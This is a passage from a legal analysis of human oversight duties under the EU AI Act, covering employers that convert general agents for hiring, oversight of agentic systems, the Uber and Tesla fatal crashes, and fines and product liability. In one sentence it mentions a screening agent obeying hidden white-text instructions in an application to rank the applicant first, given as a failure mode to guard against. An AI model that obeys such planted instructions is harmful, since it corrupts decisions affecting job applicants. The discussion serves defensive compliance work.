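The employer must also carry out the conformity assessment, prepare the technical documentation and write the instructions for use that its own recruiters must follow. Article 14(3) still distinguishes between oversight measures built in by the provider and those implemented by the deployer, but the employer is now both. An employer that buys a hiring tool may notice that the manual is vague and ask the seller for more detail. This is less likely to happen if the same HR manager writes the instructions and applies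 them.

Few employers could do all this well. Most would be better off restricting the agent to the exempt tasks or buying a tool designed for hiring.

### What the seller still owes

Under Article 25(2), the seller stops being the provider "of that specific AI system" once the employer takes over the role. It must nevertheless cooperate closely with the employer. In June 2026, CERRE wrote that the scope of this duty was still undetermined. The Digital Omnibus partly settled the matter in July by listing three things the duty includes where relevant:

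- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

Information about failure modes is probably the most useful for oversight. The seller might know that the agent skips scanned attachments, or that it sometimes follows instructions hidden in a document, such as a line in white text to rank the applicant first. If the employer knows this, it can have recruiters read the scanned attachments themselves and strip hidden text from the other documents. With technical access, the employer could also run last year's applications through a test account before connecting the agent to a live inbox.

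The documentation is more difficult, because a seller that designed its agent for invoices has had no reason to write a high-risk system's technical file and may have little about oversight to hand over. "Making available" suggests that the seller only has to share what exists, but "sufficient to assess compliance" suggests that it may have to write more. The employer can fairly expect answers to specific questions, but would find it hard to justify demanding a complete file.

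The seller may not know that it has these duties. As CERRE points out, the Act does not appear to require the employer to tell the seller about the change, and a seller with many customers may know little about how each of them uses its system. In practice, the employer has to ask the seller to meet these duties, and it won't do so if it has not realised that it is a provider.

The seller owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Read literally, this exception excludes all of Article 25(2), including the sentence that ends the seller's role as provider. The legislators can hardly have meant that, because the exception refers only to the duties to cooperate and to hand over documentation.

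### What a usage policy can shift

AI companies usually state in a usage policy what customers may not do with their products. A clause on hiring could ban that use or allow it only if a person reviews each decision. These two clauses would have very different effects, and the effect of each would also depend on the seller's other materials.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk from the start if its seller presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses. The seller is then the provider of a high-risk system, and an employer that uses it for hiring is an ordinary deployer. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed tools, and says it may set a high bar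 because many companies mention HR and recruitment in their marketing.

DLA Piper also argues that the user of a tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT, not the company behind it, defines its intended purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition and with the presumption the firm describes.

The table applies the draft guidelines to an agent that an employer uses for screening.

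| Seller's terms and marketing | Who must supply the oversight measures | Does the seller owe help under Article 25(2)? |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the agent for any task | Seller | No, because it is still the provider |
| Ban hiring in the terms but show it in advertisements | Seller | No, for the same reason |
| Allow hiring if a person reviews each decision | Seller | No, for the same reason |
| Describe only email, meetings and invoices | Employer | Yes |
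| Clearly ban high-risk uses in every document | Employer | No, because of the exception |

If the final guidelines keep this approach, the help newly listed in Article 25(2) will seldom benefit an employer that converts a general agent. Either the seller has not excluded hiring, so the agent was already high-risk and there is nothing to convert, or it has clearly excluded hiring and owes no help. The list will still apply to products like the invoice agent, whose seller describes a limited use without forbidding others. *Regulating AI Agents* treats the amended paragraph as a partial answer to the problem that some of an agent's risks appear only in deployment, but for general agents it may solve very little of that problem.

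A clear and consistent ban thus shifts the provider's duties to the employer and removes the employer's right to assistance. This is fair to the seller, which never agreed to the use, but it does little for the applicants, because the employer must now build the safeguards and knows less about the agent than the seller does. CERRE asks whether sellers should have to support such a ban with technical safeguards. An agent that refuses to rank job applicants would protect them better than a sentence in the terms of service, although customers might find ways around the refusal.

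A clause requiring human review shifts much less responsibility away from the seller than a ban on hiring does. Because the clause permits hiring, it supports the conclusion that the agent is high-risk as sold. It doesn't meet the exception in Article 25(2) because it doesn't forbid converting the agent into a high-risk system. It is also a poor deployer-implemented measure because it doesn't specify who reviews what, at which step or with what information. A seller that allows hiring with safeguards therefore takes on far more work than one that bans it, which gives sellers a reason to choose the ban.

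This analysis could change depending on how Article 25(1)(c) is read. Its phrase "has not been classified as high-risk" could mean that a system is not high-risk in law, or that its seller has not labelled it high-risk. On the second reading, a seller could wrongly treat its agent as low-risk and leave the employer to become the provider. The first reading is better, because the second would let the seller benefit from its own mistake.

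### When a buyer removes the review step

An employer can also become a provider by changing a system that was already high-risk when purchased. Suppose the employer uses the purpose-built ranking tool, whose instructions require a second, blind review before each rejection. The employer drops this review because it has a backlog.

This breaches the duty in Article 26(1) to follow the instructions. It might also be a substantial modification, which would make the employer a provider under Article 25(1)(b). A new purpose would make it one, but the tool still ranks applicants for the same jobs. In CERRE's clearer example of a new purpose, a retailer uses a tool assessed for entry-level applicants to choose existing staff for promotion. Here, the employer's status depends on whether it has made an unforeseen change to the system that affects compliance with Article 14, and that depends on how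 the software firm set up the review.

**The review is only a rule in the manual.** The employer changes its working procedure but not the software. CERRE includes changes to human oversight arrangements among the organisational changes that may affect compliance, but its list is a proposal for future guidelines, not settled law. If every such change counted as a substantial modification, an employer could become a provider because its second reviewer was absent. The better view is that the employer has breached Article 26(1) but has not substantially modified the system.

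The software holds each rejection until a second person approves it. The employer pays a contractor to alter the code so that one approval is enough. The employer has changed the system, and the firm's assessment relied on the second approval, so this is both a breach and a substantial modification. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, supports that conclusion, because one of its criteria is whether the level of risk has increased.

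**The firm supplies a setting that turns the lock off.** If the firm assessed the tool with the lock both on and off, it foresaw the change, so there is no substantial modification. Whether the employer has breached Article 26(1) depends on when the instructions allow it to use the setting. If the firm never assessed the tool without the lock, the case is closer to that of the altered code, even though the employer only clicked a box. CERRE describes a similar case, in which an HR department changes scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's interface, and treats it as ambiguous.

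The firm can therefore influence who bears the cost of later changes. CERRE observes that a provider makes a strategic choice when it decides how broadly to define the first assessment. If the firm assesses both a full second review and a review of one rejection in four, its customers can switch between them without becoming providers. The broader assessment costs the firm more and requires it to show that the lighter review is good enough.

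An employer that has altered the code needs a new conformity assessment, but under the Blue Guide a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. The employer could therefore keep the accuracy tests and concentrate on oversight, perhaps by showing that a better explanation display and random checks catch as many errors as the second review did. It can lawfully adopt a lighter procedure this way without the firm's approval, provided it completes the assessment before using the altered tool.

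The firm would have to help, because the exception in Article 25(2) covers only a change "into" a high-risk system, and its tool was already high-risk. The firm may resent helping a customer that removed its safeguard, but applicants are safer if that customer knows what the safeguard was for.

The comparison gives providers another reason to build measures in. Removing a built-in lock can trigger a new assessment, whereas an employer that ignores a rule in the manual breaks the law but leaves the existing assessment formally intact. This difference would be smaller if authorities looked at changes over time. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether small updates have together become substantial. Such checks would also suit an employer that lowers the share of rejections under review from all of them to half, and then to a tenth.

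### Whether a person can oversee an agent

Even a diligent employer may find the oversight abilities listed in Article 14(4) hard to apply to an agent. A ranking tool produces a list that a recruiter can accept or change, while the agent opens files, searches the web, writes notes and drafts emails. If it takes 15 actions for each of 600 applications, the recruiter has 9,000 actions to check. At ten seconds each, that would take 25 hours, half the time needed to read every application for five minutes.

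*Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act's approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems meant to work largely on their own. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Approving each action defeats the autonomy that made the agent worth using, while reviewing overall patterns afterwards comes too late to prevent harms that become visible only once they have accumulated. Their main example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour.

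The argument is weaker for hiring than for correspondence. A rejection is an identifiable decision with a serious effect on one person, and the agent can wait for a recruiter before making it. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every earlier action. But a recruiter who sees only the final score may not notice that the agent stopped reading after the first attachment, so the argument still applies to the steps before the decision.

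Baum and colleagues propose adding oversight before the agent acts. The "principal", the person on whose behalf the agent works, sets out rules, values and conditions under which the agent must hand over to a human. The agent works within them, and the principal then inspects the logs and the agent's explanations and improves the rules for the next round. They regard this as arguably in line with Article 14. For the screening agent, the rules might be:

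- Do not lower a score because of a career break.
- Do not contact anyone outside the company.
- Pass any application with a foreign qualification to a recruiter.
- Stop the batch if more than 5% of attachments are unreadable.

The rules have to spell out things that an employer would not need to explain to an experienced recruiter. Baum and colleagues note that a manager can ask a human subordinate whether they see why something matters, and can correct a misunderstanding in conversation. An agent lacks a recruiter's professional background, and a conversation may not change how it behaves.

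Rules written in advance cover only the problems someone has thought of, and improving them after the first vacancy does not help the applicants the agent has already rejected. A rule that tells the agent to ask when it is unsure also works only if the agent recognises that it is unsure. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine, sold metal cubes below cost and failed to recognise that customers were exploiting its prices. Newer models did much better in the same offices, but at a newspaper's headquarters the system lost more than $1,000. Where the harm is serious, withholding a permission is safer than instructing the agent to use it carefully.

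Baum and colleagues have the principal set an agent's permissions. For a screening agent, the principal would normally be the employer, acting as deployer. This seems to conflict with Article 14(3), which requires the provider to identify the oversight measures before sale. The benefits system in the Spanish guide raised the same conflict over levels of autonomy, and the same solution works here. The employer chooses permissions within limits that the provider has set and assessed.

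For an agent sold for hiring, the provider should build and test the permission system and set limits that customers cannot remove, such as requiring a person to confirm each rejection. The employer should set its own rules within those limits, following the provider's instructions on what to decide and how to check the result. The permission system would be a built-in measure, and writing the employer's rules would be a deployer-implemented one.

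This division also affects how much blame the employer deserves. Baum and colleagues argue that principals are morally answerable for what their agents do, regardless of fault, because they could have taken precautions. This argument is persuasive for an employer that chose the agent's permissions itself, but much less so for one that received an agent with unsuitable permissions it could neither see nor change.

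## Two car crashes in which blame was divided between design and supervisor

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so no court or authority has judged a failure of oversight under them. American investigators and jurors have had to judge similar failures after two fatal car crashes, one involving an Uber test car and the other a Tesla. In both, the car did not stop for people in its path, and the person supposed to supervise it was looking down, either at a phone or to find one.

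The Act did not apply to either crash. Even in the EU, it leaves vehicles largely to vehicle-approval law, although the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules on AI safety components under that law. Article 14(3) can still help to analyse what went wrong.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving software was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated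 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them.

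The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to avoid violent braking after a false alarm and to let the operator take over if the danger was real. But the software did not alert her at the start of that second. After the wait, it could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, not to lessen its severity. Hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

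An alert one second earlier would probably still have been too late, because the NTSB found that Vasquez could no longer avoid the crash when she looked up about a second before it. An alert while the classification kept changing would have been more useful.

Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. In the simulations, its braking avoided her in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed significantly.

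The NTSB was just as critical of how Uber organised its staff. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera faced each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, which should have prompted more checks. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

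On her last trip, Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where the NTSB said she had put her phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond to Herzberg. The NTSB attributed the long distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times. Uber told operators to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake, but it had no effective way to keep them attentive.

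The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign legal fault.

### Charges against the operator but not the company

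The local prosecutors had worked with Uber, so they passed the case to another county. That county's chief prosecutor wrote in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons in her letter, which she sent eight months before the NTSB adopted its report.

The case then went back to the local prosecutors. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

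NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee. The defence also said that she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone, while a television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, the distraction came partly from her employer's software. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested the defence's account.

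### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

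Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive and that Tesla let people use it on roads it was not designed for. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the driver had triggered Autopilot's warning system for inattention. Before the trial, the court held that a reasonable jury could find the design defective.

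The plaintiffs also attacked Tesla's marketing. Their lawyers said the name "Autopilot" itself showed a willingness to mislead (Fortune, 2025). The NTSB had made a similar but milder point in its Uber report, writing that names such as Autopilot, Nissan's ProPilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist can add to public confusion about how much a car does by itself.

Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the injuries, that the car had no defect and that the company had given extensive warnings. It also said that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. McGee admitted that he was wrong to be distracted, and he settled with the plaintiffs separately.

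The jury returned its verdict on 1 August 2025. It found Tesla 33% at fault, according to Tesla on Trial, a website about lawsuits against the company, which left 67% for McGee. Tesla's bill was:

- Share of the compensation: 33% of $129 million = $42.6 million
- Punitive damages, against Tesla alone: $200 million
- Total: $242.6 million

Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom declined to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

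Several of Tesla's supporters filed briefs in July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a company can cause less than half of the harm and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The appeal may settle whether Tesla did so under Florida law. Electrek reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes. That limit would reduce the total Tesla owes to about $170 million.

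The Chamber also objects to any legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. A similar argument would be weaker under Article 14(3)(a) of the AI Act, where the test is technical feasibility, not industry practice. It would still have some force, because Article 8 requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art.

### How Article 14(3) would sort the failings

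In the Act's terms, Uber was both provider and deployer, and Vasquez was the overseer. Tesla was the provider in the other crash, but it had no deployer to rely on to carry out oversight measures, because McGee was driving privately. The maker of a privately bought insulin pump is in the same position.

The table leaves out the software's failure to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, because that is the kind of error oversight is supposed to catch. The Tesla rows list the plaintiffs' allegations, and the percentages do not show how much weight the jurors gave to each one.

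| Crash | Failing | Type of measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | No alert when the one-second delay began | Built-in | Only the software could pass on what it had detected. |
| Uber | Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Built-in | Engineers decided how the two systems shared the brakes. Strictly, this is a safety control and not human oversight. |
| Uber | One operator instead of two | Deployer-implemented | Managers decided the staffing. |
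| Uber | Recordings rarely reviewed | Deployer-implemented | The camera worked, but supervisors had to watch the footage. |
| Uber | No effective answer to complacency | Both | A car can detect that someone has looked away. The employer sets shifts, breaks and checks. |
| Tesla | Weak monitoring of the driver's attention | Built-in | No employer was watching McGee. |
| Tesla | Autopilot available on unsuitable roads | Built-in | Tesla could restrict where it worked. |
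| Tesla | Misleading name and marketing | Neither | This concerns what Tesla told buyers about the system's purpose and limits. |

Uber's later changes suggest that the missing built-in measures were feasible. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and had removed the one-second delay. It had also installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber saw no increase in false alarms, though it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph.

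Uber's engineers and managers worked for the same company, so no contract or trade secret kept them from sharing information. But the engineers relied on the operator to act in an emergency, while the managers removed her colleague from the car and seldom checked whether she was watching the road. Even when one organisation is both provider and deployer, its built-in and deployer-implemented measures may not fit together.

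### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails. This protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words EPIC quotes. The Observer's *Moral crumple zones* applies the term to the Uber operator and explains that it refers to blame wrongly placed on someone who had limited control.

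The criminal outcome in Tempe fits the claim about who gets blamed. Vasquez was convicted, while Uber faced no charges for removing the second operator or switching off Volvo's automatic braking. It is harder to argue that she had too little control to deserve blame, since she could have braked in time if she had been watching. But the NTSB also concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. So although Vasquez was at fault for not watching the road, Uber was also at fault for relying so heavily on her to do it. Her share of the punishment therefore looks disproportionate, though not wholly undeserved.

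Nor did Vasquez shield Uber completely. The company paid a settlement, and Arizona's governor stopped its tests there.

The Florida verdict points the other way, but less clearly than the $243 million award might suggest. The jurors put two thirds of the fault on McGee, the driver, but they did not accept that his admitted distraction cleared Tesla, and they ordered only Tesla to pay punitive damages. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, by contrast, the jury cleared the company. Marquette Law School points out that the driver in that case was a plaintiff and had been drinking, whereas *Benavides* was the first case in which the victim was a third party. Jurors may be more willing to put all the blame on a driver who is seeking damages.

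The type of proceeding probably matters too. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty, while a civil jury can divide fault by percentage. Uber settled, so no jury did this for the Tempe crash. A jury might have assigned Uber a large share of the fault, although US law would have barred the plaintiffs from using the NTSB's report as evidence.

The Tempe records suggest that the nearest human might get the blame partly because their actions are recorded in more detail than the company's, though two cases cannot show how often this happens. The car's data showed to a hundredth of a second when Vasquez began to steer, and a camera captured every glance away from the road. Uber could not document how often its supervisors had checked the recordings. Oversight logs for a hiring tool could be just as one-sided if they recorded a recruiter's speed but not her workload.

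## Who answers in law when oversight fails

If oversight failed in the EU as it did in Tempe and Key Largo, a market surveillance authority could fine a company or order it to act, and anyone harmed could claim compensation. Under data protection law, a decision could also count as automated even though a person approved it. Each of these consequences depends on a different legal test, so a company can avoid a fine and still owe compensation.

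The table applies the rules to six failures, assuming the duties for high-risk systems are already in force. Where the last column names the provider, the liability is product liability, which covers only injury, damaged property and lost data.

| Failure | Breach of the AI Act | Whom an authority can fine or order to act | Who may owe compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider identifies no oversight measure | Article 14(3), by the provider | Provider | Provider |
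| The provider leaves to the deployer a measure it could have built in | Articles 9(5) and 14(1), by the provider, but only on the stricter reading | Provider. An order is possible even if the system complies. | Provider, if the missing feature makes the product unsafe. Deployer, if it carelessly skipped the measure. |
| A built-in measure does not work | Article 14, by the provider, and Article 20 if it does not correct the fault | Provider. Also the deployer, if it suspected a risk and kept using the system. | Provider, and the maker of a defective component |
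| The instructions describe a measure poorly | Article 13, by the provider | Provider | Provider, because instructions can make a product defective |
| The deployer does not carry out a measure the instructions describe | Article 26(1), by the deployer | Deployer | Deployer, under national law. Also the provider, if the product was defective anyway. |
| A trained overseer misses an error | Possibly none | Possibly nobody | Deployer, if national law makes it answer for its staff. Provider, if a defect contributed. |

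The overseer does not appear in any row of the table. The Act's fines apply to "operators", a term that covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A recruiter who works for a deployer is none of these. The Act alone therefore could not lead to an outcome like the one in Tempe, where only the person in the driver's seat faced charges, but national criminal law still could.

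### Fines

Providers and deployers face the same maximum fine. Under Article 99(4), which the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* reproduces, a provider that breaches Article 16 or a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 16 requires providers to meet the design requirements, including those in Article 14. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is whichever figure is lower, and the Digital Omnibus extended this lower limit to small mid-caps.

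If the firm that sells the ranking tool has a turnover of €8 million and its customer is a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion, the limits are:

- Software firm: 3% of €8 million = €240,000
- Retailer: 3% of €2 billion = €60 million

The retailer's maximum fine is 250 times the firm's, even if the firm's mistake did more harm. The actual fines could be closer to each company's share of the blame, because the authority must consider factors such as how serious the breach was, whether it was intentional or negligent, and how responsible the company was, given the measures it had taken.

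Public deployers may face no fine, because Article 99(8) lets each Member State decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies. A country could therefore fine the maker of a benefits system for a missing explanation display but not the benefits office for failing to train its officials.

The July amendments also gave some cases to the Commission's AI Office. Recital 31 of the Council of the EU's Omnibus text gives the office exclusive competence over AI systems when the same company or group provides both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, with exceptions such as areas under specific sectoral supervision. Deployers outside the group stay under national supervision. If a model company sold its own hiring agent, the AI Office might examine the override control while a national authority examined whether the employer had given recruiters time to use it. The two would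 need to share their findings for either to see the whole arrangement.

### Orders to correct or withdraw a system

Under Article 20, a provider with reason to consider that its system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, without waiting for an authority to tell it to. If the software firm learns that its override control does not save recruiters' changes, it must fix the control and tell the employers that use it.

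Article 79 covers cases where an authority has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk. The authority evaluates the system and, if it finds a breach, orders the relevant operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the authority may set the deadline, but it cannot exceed 15 working days or any shorter period in the relevant product law. A provider could repair a button in that time but could hardly design an explanation display and test it with recruiters, so it would probably need to withdraw the tool while it did that work. The provider must also correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, so a complaint about one employer can lead to changes for all the others.

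These powers are better suited to faulty AI systems than to deployers who use them badly. When an employer skips the second review, the ranking tool itself may comply fully, and Article 79 concerns bringing "the AI system into compliance". If an operator fails to correct a system, the authority must tell other countries why the system is non-compliant. The listed reasons include a system's failure to meet the design requirements but not a deployer's breach of Article 26. The authority can still fine the employer, and Article 99(1) allows Member States to add warnings and non-monetary measures. A country that wants its authority to be able to order an employer to staff the second review would be wise to provide for that power in national law.

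An authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under *Article 82*, it must require the operator to take all appropriate measures to remove that risk. This could help with the second failure in the table. If recruiters at many employers were approving bad rankings because they couldn't interpret them, the authority could require the firm to add a display without first deciding whether Article 14(3) had allowed the firm to leave it out.

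Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*. But authorities cannot yet use it to enforce Article 14 or 26, because those articles and the rules on which systems are high-risk take effect later.

### A supplier that refuses to cooperate

The July amendments introduced a fine for breaching the "obligations of providers and operators" under Article 25(2) and (4). A component supplier that refuses to sign the written agreement under Article 25(4) may or may not be liable for the fine, depending on what it supplies.

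It probably applies to the model company in the ranking tool example. The Act's definition of a provider includes companies that develop general-purpose models and place them on the market, so the model company is a provider and therefore an operator. The software firm can also complain to the AI Office about the model company under Article 89(2).

It is less certain whether the cloud host and the degree service can be fined, because the definition of an operator does not mention component suppliers. On balance, an authority would struggle to fine a supplier that sells neither AI systems nor general-purpose models. Courts usually read penalties narrowly, and the legislators left the definition of an operator unchanged when they added the fine. The Omnibus recitals on enforcement do not explain the addition. One could still argue that the fine must cover these suppliers, because Article 25(4)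 imposes the agreement only on the provider and the third party, so the words "and operators" seem to add little to that paragraph unless they mean the third party.

Even the model company may not be in breach if it refuses to do business. The software firm, however, breaches Article 25(4) if it sells the tool without the agreement. The threat of a fine therefore gives the firm a strong reason to change suppliers, but may give the model company little reason to sign.

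### Compensation for a defective product

Fines do not compensate a patient whose insulin pump delivered an overdose. The main EU law under which she can claim compensation is the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). She has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The text said 9 December until the EU corrected it in May 2026, and some summaries, including the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, give the old date. Older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985.

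Member States have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). If a country is late, a patient there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private manufacturer. The national court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the patient might have a claim against the state for the delay. The same pump could therefore temporarily carry different legal risks in different Member States.

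**Who counts as a manufacturer.** Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Under recital 13 of *Liability for defective products* (European Union, 2024), AI system providers should be treated as manufacturers. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that puts it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. The directive does not list deployers among the liable parties, so a hospital that only uses the pump is not liable under it.

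A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer if it then makes the product available or puts it into service. The directive uses the definition of substantial modification in product safety rules where there is one, so the AI Act's definition will probably apply. A hospital that rewrites the pump's software and supplies the pump to patients probably makes it available. A hospital that uses the altered pump only on its own wards may do neither, because the directive defines putting into service as the first use of a product that nobody has marketed before. The AI Act would still make that hospital a provider. A court could close this gap by treating the altered pump as a new product. A hospital that counts as a manufacturer would not be liable for a defect in a part its modification did not affect.

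A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers its design, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. The pump could therefore be defective if it has no dose limit or if its manual does not explain when the doctor must check a dose.

If a defect in the dosing software causes €300,000 of harm, the patient can claim the full amount from either the pump maker or the software specialist. Whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. However, if the specialist is a small company and its contract with the pump maker waives that right, the pump maker cannot recover anything from it. The specialist also has a defence if the pump's design or the pump maker's instructions caused the defect.

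Under Article 13(1), the manufacturer's liability to the patient is not reduced when an act or omission by a third party, such as the hospital, also contributed to the damage. The Florida jury, by contrast, made Tesla pay only 33% of the compensation because the driver was also at fault. Under the directive, a bystander could claim the full compensation from the maker of a defective car, which could then pursue the driver under national law. Only fault by the injured person, or by someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the award.

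A provider that relies on deployer-implemented measures therefore takes a financial risk. If the pump was safe with the hospital's second check and the hospital skipped it, the manufacturer can argue that the pump was not defective. But if the court finds that the pump should have had a built-in limit, the manufacturer owes the full amount even though the hospital skipped the check.

**Presumptions.** The court must presume a defect in any of three situations, although the manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise:

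- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after the patient has made a plausible claim.
- The product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the risk that caused the harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

If proof is excessively difficult, particularly because the technology is complex, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court also presumes causation when there is a defect and the damage is typical of it.

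The second presumption connects the directive to Article 14. A patient who shows that the pump maker identified no oversight measure would have a good argument that the pump was defective. Until August 2028, when Article 14 starts to apply to medical devices, the patient would have to rely on medical device law instead. A hospital's breach of Article 26 does not trigger the presumption, because it concerns the hospital's conduct, not the product.

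The division of work also affects access to evidence. The directive lets the patient demand evidence that the defendant holds, but the record of what the doctor checked may be at the hospital. Unless the hospital is also a defendant, she depends on national rules on getting documents from third parties. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable, but Article 26 may require the hospital to keep its logs for only six months.

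### Discrimination and other harms outside the directive

Most of the examples in Annex III fall outside the directive, so the EU's strictest compensation rules do little for people harmed by hiring or benefits systems. According to recital 24, discrimination, privacy infringements and pure economic loss do not by themselves lead to liability. A nurse wrongly rejected for a job or a family wrongly refused benefits would therefore usually get nothing from the software firm under the directive. It does cover medically recognised psychological injury, but a rejected applicant who became depressed would still have to show that the tool was unsafe and that this caused the illness.

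The nurse would do better to sue the employer under equality law. She does not have to prove fault, and once she has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. Getting those facts is difficult. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to find out whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information could count against the employer.

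The AI Act will help applicants a little. Article 26(11), in the European Commission text, requires employers to tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used on them. Under Article 86, an applicant who believes a decision has harmed her fundamental rights can ask the employer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the amended Article 77, in the Future of Life Institute text, equality bodies can also obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which can request them from the provider or the deployer. An applicant would still find it hard to make the software firm pay. Whether she could sue it as well as the employer would depend on national law, much as *Mobley v. Workday* depended on whether a vendor can be the employers' agent.

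For other harms, the injured person usually has to rely on national fault law, which generally requires careless conduct, damage and a causal link. If a hospital skipped a second check that the manual required, the manual is good evidence of what a careful hospital would have done. A hospital that did everything Article 26 requires may still be liable if a trained doctor carelessly missed a wrong dose, because employers in many countries are liable for their employees' negligence. In Germany, breaching a law that protects individuals can itself support a claim, but courts have not yet decided whether Articles 14 and 26 are laws of that kind.

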